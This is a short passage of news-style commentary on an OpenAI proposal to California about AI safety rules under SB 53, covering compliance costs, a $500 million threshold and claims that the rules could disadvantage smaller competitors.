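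Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, which would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He thought the rules might be necessary anyway. OpenAI itself wrote in 2025 that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot". The $500 million threshold would protect most start-ups for now if it also applied to the new duties.

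OpenAI's proposal would also slow development more than anything now in SB 53. The company said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and it was asking California to impose similar ones on its competitors. Those competitors would still not need anyone's permission to train or release a model.
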